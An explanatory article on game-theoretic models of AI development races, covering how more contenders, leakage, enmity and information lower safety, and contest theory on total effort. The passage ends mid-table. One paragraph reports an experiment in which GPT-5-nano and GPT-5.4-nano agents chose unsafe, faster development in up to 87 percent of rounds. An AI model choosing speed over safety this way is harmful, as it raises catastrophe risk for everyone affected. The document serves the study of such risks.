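# The Number of Competitors in AI Races, and How Leakage Adds to Them

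## What a contender is and what changes when one is added

An AI race is a competition among developers to be the first to build an AI system much more capable than existing ones. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or beyond the human level. Most of the developers are companies, usually called labs, but governments, especially those of the United States and China, have a large stake in which developer wins. Winning could bring enormous profits or lasting strategic power. The race worries safety researchers because precautions take time, and a developer in a hurry may skip some of them when building a system that could do catastrophic harm.

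In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a small mathematical model to study how the number of developers affects the danger of an AI race, and concluded that extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. Some later models give the same result, some put the greatest danger at two teams, and in others the closeness of the rivals matters more. All of these models draw on older economic research on contests, patent races and the entry of firms into markets. The number of teams can also grow without anyone founding a lab from nothing, because others can acquire a developer's capability through theft, copying or imitation.

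Calling AI competition a "race" simplifies it. An essay in Lawfare objects that the competition has no finish line, and that a leader's progress often speeds up competitors, who copy it. The models still work without a finish line, because they require only a prize that goes mainly to whoever is ahead. The second objection is more serious because it concerns who the competitors are.

### The basic terms in one example

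Suppose several labs want the same prize. The prize (V) is what the winner gains over the losers, here set at 100. Each lab can work carefully, at speed 1, or hurry, at speed 1.5. A lab's chance of winning is its share of the combined speed, so a hurrying lab beats a single careful one 60 percent of the time. Each hurrying lab also creates a separate 21 percent chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. The two speeds come from a game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), where a company advances 1 step per round by playing safe and 1.5 by playing unsafe. The other numbers are illustrative.

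| | Two labs | Three labs |
|---|---|---|
| All careful: each lab expects | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| One hurries: that lab expects | 47.4 | 33.9 |
| All hurry: each lab expects | 31.2 | 16.4 |
| All hurry: chance of disaster | 38% | 51% |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no lab gains by changing only its own. With two labs, both being careful is an equilibrium, because a lab that began to hurry would drop from 50 to 47.4. With three labs, each gains by hurrying whatever the other two do, so the only equilibrium has all three hurrying, and each ends up with half of what it would have if all stayed careful.

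Adding a third lab makes hurrying worthwhile because hurrying then raises a lab's chance of winning by a larger proportion. A lab that accepts a 21 percent chance of losing everything needs its chance of winning to rise by about 27 percent to break even. With two labs, hurrying raises that chance from 50 to 60 percent, a 20 percent increase, which is too little. With three, it raises it from 33.3 to 42.9 percent, a 29 percent increase, which is just enough. The example is deliberately close to a tipping point. If each hurrying lab added only a 10 percent chance of disaster, two labs would already hurry, and at 30 percent three would still be careful.

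An externality is a cost or benefit of a team's choice that falls on others. When the first of three careful labs starts to hurry, it gains about half a point and the other two lose a combined 21.5 points. Part of that loss comes from a lower chance of winning the prize and part from the risk of a shared disaster. Models differ on who a disaster harms. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, a setback wipes out only the earnings of the company that suffers it, while in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the industry's most advanced technology creates a single hazard for every firm. A shared hazard also weakens the case for staying out. Wioletta Dziuda, co-author of a model of this kind, explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they were in the market, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

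Real labs can choose among more than two levels of safety. A team's safety level is the share of possible precautions it takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Armstrong and colleagues treat the winner's safety level as the probability that its AI works without a disaster. They describe how teams might reach an equilibrium by repeatedly trimming their precautions in response to each other's cuts, until no team gains from cutting further.

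The lead is the difference between the first team and the second, in capability or in months. In the two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), each firm picks a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment and its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so the firm in the lead is the one that has moved faster overall. Real leads are harder to measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that scores models on a common capability index, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro of March 2026 about 158 and xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta of April about 149. The gap is about nine points, or more than four months, because Grok 4.3 Beta also scored below a model that OpenAI had released the previous December.

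### Contenders, users and followers

A contender is a team with a real chance of reaching the prize first or of changing what the leader does, and n is the number of contenders. Influence on the leader matters as much as a chance of winning. In the version of the Armstrong model where every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins, but its precautions depend entirely on how close the second team is.

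Most organisations that work with AI do neither. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) places the companies that develop large models in the middle of a long chain, with chip designers, cloud companies and data suppliers upstream and application builders, business users and consumers downstream. Users increase the prize, because more customers make winning more lucrative, but they don't increase n.

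A reseller can look like a contender on a scoreboard. In October 2026 the software platform GitHub released Copilot Fusion, a coding tool that passes work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and it came within two points of the best entry on one coding index. Little of the tool would remain if both suppliers withdrew their models. GitHub's owner, Microsoft, does train models, so the test applies to what an organisation does, not its name.

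A distant follower trains its own models but is too far behind for any leader to change its plans in response. The label is temporary. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the time open models take to catch up has halved with each generation.

The hard case is a lab that holds a stolen frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) but lacks the chips to train the next one. A formula from Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, helps here. Gan models the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. A lab's capability F grows at the pace

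φ(F) × (xK)^ε,

where K is the lab's computing power, x is the share of it that goes into capability research, and φ(F) is how much a model of capability F speeds up the research itself. Gan sets ε at one half, so four times the computing power only doubles the pace.

Theft raises F to the leader's level at once and leaves K unchanged. A thief with a hundredth of the leader's chips moves at a tenth of the leader's pace. With Gan's other numbers, and with both stocks of chips growing at the same rate, the second half of the climb would take the leader about 3 months, this thief about 18 months, and a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips about 8 months. The thief also needs chips to run what it has stolen, since a trained model is of little use without computing power, as Akimitsu (2026) remarks in *Artificial Intelligence*.

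A five-month delay rules a team out if the first to arrive takes the whole prize. But in Gan's calibration, customers can still switch to a later model, and even a full year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by only 2.5. A thief that is short of chips is therefore a very well-equipped user at first. It becomes a contender if the prize stays open for longer than the chip shortage delays the thief, or if the leader changes course because of it. For example, if the leader cuts back on testing because it fears the thief, the thief becomes a contender even if the fear was mistaken.

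### Five things that can change

The claim that more competitors make a race more dangerous may refer to any of these quantities:

- each team's precautions, that is, its safety level
- each team's spending, whether of money, staff or chips
- total spending by all the teams
- the arrival date, when the first team reaches the prize
- the total chance of catastrophe over the whole race

Adding a contender can move spending per lab and total spending in opposite directions. Suppose two labs spend $50 billion a year each. A third joins, and all three settle at $40 billion because each now has a smaller chance of winning. Spending per lab has fallen by a fifth, and total spending has risen by a fifth. The arrival date could move either way. Each lab works more slowly, which pushes the date back, but if breakthroughs are partly luck, the first success among three labs tends to come sooner than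 the first among two.

A later date is not always safer either. Gan separates the risk of having a powerful model in use, which grows with each month, from the risk of training a stronger model with unknown properties, which grows with each gain in capability. Going slowly gives safety research more time to reduce both risks, but it also means more months of exposure. If safety research produced no new knowledge, delay would only add to the risk from models already in use.

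Modellers also choose which quantities to hold fixed. Gan fixes safety research at 5 percent of each lab's computing power and lets labs choose their speed, while Armstrong and colleagues assign capability at random and let teams choose only their precautions. Racing harder therefore means doing more research in Gan's model and taking fewer precautions in the other. In one variant of Gan's model, each lab's research share can fall as labs join while the total risk rises.

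### Dividing a stock or bringing new resources

Anyone who adds a team to a model has to decide where the team's people and chips come from. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) fix the industry's total resources, so six firms have no more between them than three would. The firms divide these resources between speed and safety, and anything extra for speed must come from safety.

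In Gan's model, by contrast, each lab has its own computing power, so going from three labs to four increases the industry's total computing power by a third, and speed can rise without any cut in safety work. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each added team also brings a new random draw of capability from the same range. The best of two draws averages two-thirds of the maximum and the best of five averages five-sixths, so the leading team tends to be more capable when there are more teams.

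How fast the labs advance depends on whether a new lab brings its own chips or shares existing ones. By Gan's formula, two labs that share one lab's chips equally each advance at about 71 percent of the original pace, while a second lab with its own chips advances at the full pace. A model must also specify how much danger a new lab adds, which need not match the chips it adds. In Gan's main version, each of n labs carries 1/n of the industry's hazard, so a new lab adds chips but, at an unchanged pace, no danger. This isolates the effect of rivalry on the labs' choices, but it leaves out the most obvious reason to worry about another lab, that it is one more place where something can go wrong. Gan runs a second version in which every lab keeps its full hazard.

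Real entrants fall somewhere between division and addition. Researchers who leave one lab to found another take their skills with them, which is a division. New investors and data centres are additions, though perhaps slow ones. Akimitsu reports that three firms make essentially all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Until supply grows, a new lab gets much of its hardware by outbidding the others. A stolen or copied model is much closer to pure addition, because the original owner still has it.

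### Who the contenders are in late 2026

A lab counts as a contender here if it trains its own general-purpose models and placed near the top of a broad public comparison during 2026. On September 4, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the leading labs in this order: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Moonshot, Z.AI and Google. Moonshot and Z.AI are Chinese, and the other five are American. Two more Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, qualify because they were in the top tier in March on a leaderboard where people vote on models' answers (Stanford HAI, 2026). That makes nine contenders, five American and four Chinese. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that all five American labs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement, on September 29. The sixth signatory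 was Nvidia, which matters to the race mainly as its chip supplier.

The count of nine is uncertain, partly because it depends on the cut-off. A cut-off at the top six in September would have excluded Google, but on October 28 Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon first on an updated version of the same index. Rankings of released models also leave out what labs have developed but not released.

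Other criteria change the count much more. On the March leaderboard, only four companies, all American, stood within 25 points of one another. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, but only 8 whose models offered the best performance available at their price, and others typically replaced them within months. Akimitsu measures usage and finds it about as concentrated as a market of nine equal firms. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats two states as the players, the United States and China. A tenth lab in California or Beijing would not change n if states are the unit.

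## How added teams lower safety in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Armstrong and colleagues published their model as a technical report in 2013 and in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Several later models of AI races extend it or try to correct its weaknesses.

Each of n teams has a capability c, which it cannot change, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Each team's capability is a separate random draw between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins and builds its AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

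A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how bad a team thinks a rival's safe victory is. Teams have no reason to cut corners when e = 0, because they value a rival's success as much as their own, but when e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 point to its score. If μ is 0.5, the least capable team possible can beat the most capable one when the first takes no precautions and the second takes all of them. If μ is 3, that 1 point is only a third of the range of capability. A high μ therefore makes races safer, and near μ = 0 the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines μ, but they suggest steering research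 towards approaches where taking risks helps a team little.

### When no team knows anyone's capability

In the simplest version of the model, teams don't even know their own capability. A lab could be in this position if it knows exactly what staff and money it has but not how hard AGI is or which route leads there.

Suppose all n teams have chosen the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. One team considers lowering its level by a tiny amount ε.

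1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost to its best rival by less than ε, and the chance of that is about ε/μ, however many rivals there are.
2. Winning is worth s, and letting a rival win is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × es/μ.
3. The cut does harm if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. Its AI is then more likely to fail by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n.

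The gain equals the loss when

s = μ/(en).

Each team gains by reducing its precautions if they are above this level and by adding to them if they are below it. If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

When μ = 3 and e = 1, a race with up to three teams carries no risk. A fourth team lowers everyone's safety level to 0.75, which makes the risk 25 percent. With six teams, the risk is 50 percent.

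The derivation shows that extra teams lower safety because each team then risks less by cutting it. A team that is less likely to win is also less likely to be the one whose AI goes wrong. The gain from cutting safety stays the same, since it does not depend on n.

The formula also contains e and n only as a product, so halving enmity improves safety as much as halving the number of teams. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to the model a pledge by every firm to give part of any enormous AI profits to good causes, which makes losing less painful. By their formula, if firms pledge half the prize and consider the donation half as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls by a third, so six teams that start at e = 1 behave as four would at e = 1.

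### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its capability x, but not its rivals', can work out how likely it is to win. Armstrong and colleagues find that it chooses

s(x) = x/K, where K = e(n − 1) + 1,

and takes full precautions if x is K or more. Strong teams are careful because they will probably win anyway. Weak teams gamble because they probably won't, and so have less to lose from a lower safety level.

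Each extra team raises K. Some teams that used to take full precautions now cut them, and those that were already cutting cut further. It would be natural to conclude that the total risk must rise too. The chance of disaster is

- 1 − nμ/((n + 1)K) if μ is less than K
- (K/μ)ⁿ/(n + 1) if μ is K or more.

The second expression can fall as n grows. At e = 0.5, teams with a capability below 1.5 take risks when there are two teams, and this threshold rises to 3 when there are five. The results depend on how much of the full capability range lies below the threshold.

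| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 3: chance that every team is below K | 25% | 100% |
| μ = 3: chance of disaster | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| μ = 6: chance that every team is below K | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| μ = 6: chance of disaster | 2.1% | 0.5% |

More capable teams always have higher scores in this version, so a risk-taker can win only if every team is weak enough to take risks. At μ = 6, each team has a 50 percent chance of being a risk-taker when there are five teams, compared with 25 percent when there are two. But five teams are less likely than two to all be weak, so a strong, careful team is more likely to win.

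The exception is quite narrow. At e = 0.5, five teams are safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8, at which point the risk with two teams is already only about 5 percent. The benefit also disappears as more teams are added. At μ = 6, the risk is lowest with five teams, higher with ten than with two, and about 46 percent with twenty.

### When every team knows every capability

If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins. If it leads the second team by Δ and chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety level to just below s − Δ, which gives a payoff of about s − Δ. Staying behind gives the second team (1 − e)s. The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ is larger than e.

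For example, a leader that is 0.2 ahead at e = 0.5 sets its safety level at 0.4. The second team could overtake by setting its own safety level just below 0.2, for a payoff of just under 0.2. Staying behind is worth 0.2, because the leader's AI has a 40 percent chance of working and the second team values a safe victory by the leader at 0.5. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by overtaking.

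Extra teams do their damage here by crowding the top. As Bova and colleagues put it in explaining the model, the gap between the best two capabilities is more often small when there are more competitors. On average it is μ/(n + 1). The chance of disaster is

- 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is no more than e
- the same expression plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) if μ is more than e.

With public information and μ = e = 1, the probability of disaster is 1 − 1/(n + 1), or 67 percent with two teams, 75 percent with three and 83 percent with five. Adding teams always raises the risk when information is public, though it can lower the risk when information is private. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, for example, five teams with private information are safer than two, but with public information the probability of disaster is 18.7 percent for five teams and 8.1 percent for two. Anything that brings the second team closer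 to the leader, including leakage, also lowers the leader's safety level, even if n stays the same.

The three versions can be compared at μ = 3 and e = 1:

| Teams | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 14.8% | 29.6% |
| 3 | 0% | 25.0% | 39.8% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 40.0% | 47.9% |
| 6 | 50.0% | 57.1% | 59.7% |
| 9 | 66.7% | 70.0% | 70.5% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends on enmity. At e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, two teams run a risk of 78 percent with private information and 67 percent with public. In the table, information changes the risk a great deal when there are two teams and hardly at all when there are nine, because competition among nine teams removes most precautions in every version. The paper does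 not discuss this pattern.

### Choosing only once

Each team in the model picks its safety level once and cannot react to what the others do. *Racing to Ruin*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, criticises the model for this, because it rules out teams watching each other and slowing down together. Real labs might slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if all his competitors would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

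Fudenberg and Koh instead model two firms that each advance until they decide to stop for good. If each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. They say the argument extends to more than two firms. But if firms learn of a stop too slowly, then even with the same number of firms there are equilibria in which nobody ever stops and disaster is certain.

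Companies' reactions to rivals can also lower safety. According to GovAI's policy brief on company safety frameworks, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicate that they consider a model's risk relative to competitors' models. A company might therefore weaken its safeguards after a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. The rationale is that this adds little to the existing risk, but GovAI points out that a company can easily misjudge a rival's capabilities or safeguards. This is similar to the gradual trimming of safety in the Armstrong model, and more rivals would make it more likely that at least one has weak safeguards that others could use to justify weakening their own. The frameworks permit this, but that is not evidence that any company has done it.

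Experiments with repeated choices offer some evidence that rivals affect safety, but not yet that the number of rivals does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between slow, safe development and fast, unsafe development. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and less likely the further ahead they were. These findings are exploratory, because the researchers' preregistered predictions, about the level of risk and people's attitudes to it, both failed.

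Participants who were ahead in the experiment took fewer risks, which agrees with the public-information version of the model, where a bigger lead makes the leader more careful. Participants who fell behind took more risks, whereas in the model a team that is far behind gives up on overtaking. The payoffs may explain part of this difference, since unsafe play in the experiment earned more in every round and only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback.

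The experiment had only two players per race, so it cannot test the effect of adding a third. *Humans Are More Diverse* ran a similar game with three, four and five AI agents. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16.2, 26.8 and 21.9 percent of the time, respectively, and those based on GPT-5.4-nano 83.7, 87.0 and 84.0 percent. Neither rate rises steadily with the number of players, but the payoffs and prompt length also changed, so the results don't isolate the effect of group size.

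### A certain winner whose safety alone counts

The highest score always wins in the Armstrong model, so the tiniest advantage can decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise the model for two states by adding luck. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

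where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a better score raises the chance of winning. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 percent of the time at m = 1, 73 percent at m = 5 and 98 percent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

When states know only their own capability, or nobody's, more decisiveness always increases the risk, unless the risk is zero. A state has little reason to give up safety for a small advantage that luck may cancel. The Armstrong model is therefore at the dangerous extreme in this respect. Luck can also change whether public or private information is more dangerous. In one set of simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with high enmity, public information was more dangerous than private only when decisiveness (m) was above about 6.

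Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results openly. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States then spent heavily and continued despite Edward Teller's fear that a test might ignite the atmosphere. The timing fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have made it hurry anyway.

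The assumption that only the winner's safety level counts errs in the other direction, because a losing team may run dangerous tests of its own before the race is over. Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety be a weighted average of the two states' levels. This makes both states less careful, because part of the benefit of a state's precautions now goes to its rival if the rival wins. With no information and e = 1, giving the two states equal weight halves their precautions. Two states that would each have chosen a safety level of 0.8 would choose 0.4, and the chance of disaster would triple from 20 to 60 percent.

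### Equal enmity

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity towards every other, so their model leaves out who the extra team is, which probably matters a lot in practice. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States would not have taken the same risks if its rival for the atomic bomb had been Britain instead of Germany.

The public-information version is easy to adapt to unequal enmity. Each rival has its own enmity and its own distance behind the leader, and the leader must keep its safety level low enough that none of them wants to overtake it. If the second team is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. If a third team then joins, 0.4 behind with an enmity of 1, the leader must lower its safety level to 0.4. A third-place team with high enmity can therefore reduce safety more than a second-place team with low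 enmity, though a third-place team with low enmity might not reduce it at all.

Teams can also differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a state that cares more will still lower its precautions when it races against one that cares less.

### Speed at the expense of safety

A team in the Armstrong model has only one way to raise its score, which is to give up safety, and every point of safety costs exactly one point of score. Real labs can also hire people and buy chips. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), each developer divides its inputs between performance p and safety, and the safety it gets is

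s = A × Xᵅ × p^(−θ),

where X is the input it spends on safety, A and α describe how productive that spending is, and θ is how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. (Safety here is a quantity of output and need not stay between 0 and 1.) A developer with more to spend can have more of both, so a faster race need not be a less careful one. But if θ is above zero, standing still on safety spending means falling behind. At θ = 0.5, a developer that doubles performance without spending more on safety ends up with about 29 percent less of it.

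This changes the effect of an extra team. If it drives the other teams to buy more chips, and they spend enough of the new resources on safety, their precautions could stay the same or even improve. The simple subtraction in the Armstrong model rules this out. It also rules out the possibility that teams keep their safety budgets intact but become more dangerous because their systems are harder to control.

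### The advice to merge

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge. They also suggest joint projects as one way to reduce enmity. They think splitting teams up would be useful only in very specific situations, where private information makes having more teams safer. Even then, the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

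In the no-information version with μ = 3 and e = 1, going from six teams to four cuts the risk from 50 to 25 percent. That calculation gives a merged team a single random draw of capability, as if it were no stronger than either of its parts. A real merger is supposed to combine the teams' strengths, so the effect on safety depends on which teams merge. Suppose three teams have public capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 and an enmity of 1. The leader is 0.4 ahead, so its safety level is 0.4. If it absorbs one of the others and reaches 1.2, its lead over the remaining team and its safety level both rise to at least 0.7. If the two weaker teams merge instead and reach 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 90 percent, even though there is one team fewer.

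## Total effort and wasted prizes when many compete

Economists who work on contests study how much rivals choose to spend on winning, which the Armstrong model leaves out. Gordon Tullock proposed their standard model in 1980 for rivals bidding for a political favour, and others have since applied it to lawsuits, elections and research races.

### The Tullock contest

Each of n contenders decides how much to spend and never gets the money back, whether it wins or loses. A contest success function is the rule that turns the efforts of all rivals into each one's chance of winning. In a Tullock contest, a contender that spends x₁ wins with probability

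x₁ᵅ/(x₁ᵅ + x₂ᵅ + ... + xₙᵅ),

where α is the decisiveness of the contest. A contender that spends twice as much as its only rival has odds of 2 to 1 if α = 1 and 8 to 1 if α = 3. The labs in the opening example faced this rule with α = 1 and speed in place of money, and Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also use a Tullock function in their model.

The equilibrium for equal contenders takes three steps.

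1. Suppose everyone spends x. If one contender spends an extra dollar, its chance of winning rises by α(n − 1)/(n²x).
2. That is worth V × α(n − 1)/(n²x) to it, where V is the prize.
3. The extra dollar pays for itself as long as this is more than a dollar, so spending settles where V × α(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1.

Each contender therefore spends α(n − 1)V/n², and together they spend α(n − 1)V/n, as Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, also derives. With a prize of 100 and α = 1:

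| Contenders | Each spends | All spend | Each expects after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 80.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 90.0 | 1.0 |

Each contender spends the most when there are two and less as more join, but total spending keeps rising. When two labs spend 25 each, one more dollar raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1 percentage point, which is worth a dollar. If a third lab joins and also spends 25, the same dollar raises the chance by only 0.89 points. All three then cut their spending to 22.2 each, where one more dollar again adds a full point.

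Rent dissipation is the share of the prize's value that rivals together spend trying to win it. At α = 1 with n equal rivals, it is (n − 1)/n, so the first few rivals account for most of it. A third contender raises it by 16.7 percentage points. If the nine contenders of late 2026 were equals in a contest like this, a tenth would raise it by only 1.1 points.

Weaker labs may not spend at all. Corchón's general result for α = 1 implies that a newcomer facing k equal labs spends something only if its cost per unit of effort is less than k/(k − 1) times theirs. With two labs already in the race, a third can have almost double their costs and still compete. With nine, a tenth competes only if its costs are less than 12.5 percent above theirs. A weak newcomer also adds less effort than an equal one. If a third lab has costs 50 percent higher than the first two, total effort rises from 50 to 57,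 compared with 67 if its costs are the same.

### When spending decides more

The formula works only if contenders expect at least to break even, since otherwise they would rather spend nothing. This requires α to be no more than n/(n − 1), which is 2 with two contenders, 1.5 with three and 1.11 with ten. At α = 1.5, for example, three contenders spend 33.3 each, so their total spending equals the prize. With four, the formula gives a total of 112.5, which is more than the prize, so a contender who expected this outcome would drop out.

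Tullock and others took such results to mean that rivals could rationally spend more in total than the prize was worth. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) showed that two rivals never spend more than its value on average in equilibrium. Above α = 2, they choose their spending at random, so neither can predict what the other will spend and narrowly exceed it. If they can choose any amount, their total spending equals the value of the prize on average.

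This also explained much of the theory's apparent failure in an experiment by Millner and Pratt, in which pairs competed for a prize of $8. At α = 1, the two competitors together spent 56 percent of the prize, close to the predicted 50 percent. At α = 3, they spent 84 percent, while the old formula, which doesn't apply at that value, predicted 150 percent.

As α grows without bound, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bid wins and everyone pays their own bid. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries worked out all its equilibria in *The all-pay auction with complete information* (1996). When two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100, each bids a random amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. Each spends 50 on average, for an expected total of 100. With three equal rivals, each can spend 33.3 on average, or one can stay out while the other two bid as before.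 The expected total is 100 in both cases, and it stays the same for any larger number of equal rivals.

If the three strongest contenders all differ in strength, only the top two spend anything. A contender's strength here is the most it would spend to win for certain, which is higher if it values the prize more or turns money into results more efficiently. With strengths of 100, 80 and 60, the strongest spends 40 on average, the second spends 32 and the third spends nothing, for a total of 72.

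Raising the second contender's strength to 95 would raise the expected total effort to about 93, while removing the third would not change it. If the third caught up with the second at 80, the expected total would be between 70 and 72, depending on which of many equilibria the rivals played. More competition can therefore slightly reduce total effort. How close the top two are matters much more than how many contenders are behind them, much as in the Armstrong model with public information.

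The effect of adding another lab therefore depends partly on how much luck remains in AI research. If a lab with half the leader's budget still has a fair chance of making the key breakthrough, the Tullock contest with a low α fits better, and each added lab increases total effort. If the largest training run nearly always produces the best model, the all-pay auction fits better, and total effort depends mainly on whether the leader has a near equal.

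### An all-pay contest for AGI

Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri (2020) built an all-pay contest specifically for AGI, and concluded that the number of competing teams would probably never be very large. In their two-team version, a team that invests x against a rival's y succeeds with probability

a × x/(b + x + y).

Here a is the highest chance of success a team could reach with its knowledge and technology, and b is how hard the research is for that team. Because b can be above zero, both teams may fail.

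Each team in this model tries to maximise its chance of winning rather than its profit, and stops investing only when it no longer expects to break even. With a prize of 1 and a cost of c per unit of investment, a team reaches that point when the two teams' combined investment equals a/c − b. The team with the higher value of a/c − b is willing to keep investing past the point where the other would lose money, so it ends up as the only active team. The result extends to any number of teams, and several can be active only if they tie exactly for the highest value.

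Suppose both teams have b = 0.2 and c = 1, while a is 0.9 for the first and 0.8 for the second. The first invests 0.7. The second would enter only if total investment were below 0.6, so it stays out.

The result depends heavily on what the leading team wants. If the first team maximises profit instead, it has less reason to keep investing, and the second team enters. In this example the second team, though weaker, then invests 0.51 and the first only 0.09. Actual labs have investors who want profits and founders who want to be first, and in the model, whether the second team enters depends on which group prevails.

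Naudé and Dimitri thought that perhaps half a dozen teams could seriously compete, and noted that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning. Of these three, only Google is among the nine contenders of late 2026. The estimate was fairly close, but patents were a poor guide to which companies would compete. The number of contenders also does not confirm the model, which allows only one active team unless there is a tie.

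Naudé and Dimitri also considered a second prize, for advanced AI that falls short of AGI. This raises both teams' investment and the chance that one of them reaches AGI, because a team that falls short can still win something. Labs already have such a prize in the revenue from their current models. A tax on the winner lowers both investment and the chance of AGI. In the example, a 50 percent tax would cut the first team's investment from 0.7 to 0.25, and a tax of about 78 percent would stop it. Naudé and Dimitri suggest making the tax higher the less friendly the AGI is, which assumes that a government could measure friendliness and still collect taxes after an unfriendly AGI had been built.

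### Why tournament organisers often want two entrants

A research tournament offers a prize for the best solution to a problem, such as a new weapon design. In *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, Fullerton and McAfee (1999) concluded that for a large class of contests, the best number of competitors for an organiser who wants effort is only two. Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale reached the same number in 2003 for contests in which the quality of an innovation depends on spending and not on luck.

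The main reason is that extra entrants dilute incentives. A mediocre third entrant lowers the best two researchers' chances of winning, which gives them less reason to work hard. Each entrant may also need its own laboratory and staff before it can produce anything, and the organiser has to offer enough to make that worthwhile. Fullerton and McAfee therefore focus mainly on getting the right two entrants, and propose filling the places in the tournament through an auction that the most qualified researchers would win.

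If a few rare ideas are worth far more than the rest, an organiser may prefer many competitors making independent attempts to just two, even if each attempt is less intense. *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, by List, van Soest and colleagues, finds that effort rises with the number of contestants if very good luck is common and falls if it is rare. With many rivals, somebody is likely to be lucky, which can make extra effort either pointless or necessary, depending on how common very good luck is.

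The organiser's aims are nearly the opposite of a safety regulator's. An organiser wants two well-matched rivals because each works as hard as possible, which is worrying if the work is dangerous. But the tournament results do not cover precautions, because the researchers in these models do not choose them.

### How people behave in experiments

Economists have run many Tullock contests with real money, and Roman Sheremeta's reviews of this research show that people usually spend more than the equilibrium predicts. His own experiments suggest that some people enjoy winning for its own sake.

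*Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests* (Lim, Matros and Turocy, 2013) is the clearest test of group size. Participants competed in groups of two, four or nine for a prize of 1,000 tokens, with α = 1. Each received 1,200 tokens per round and could spend any number of them. They played ten rounds, in a new group of the same size each time, and were paid for one round chosen at random, at 100 tokens to the dollar.

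| Group size | Predicted spending per person | Actual spending per person | Predicted total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 331 | 500 | 662 |
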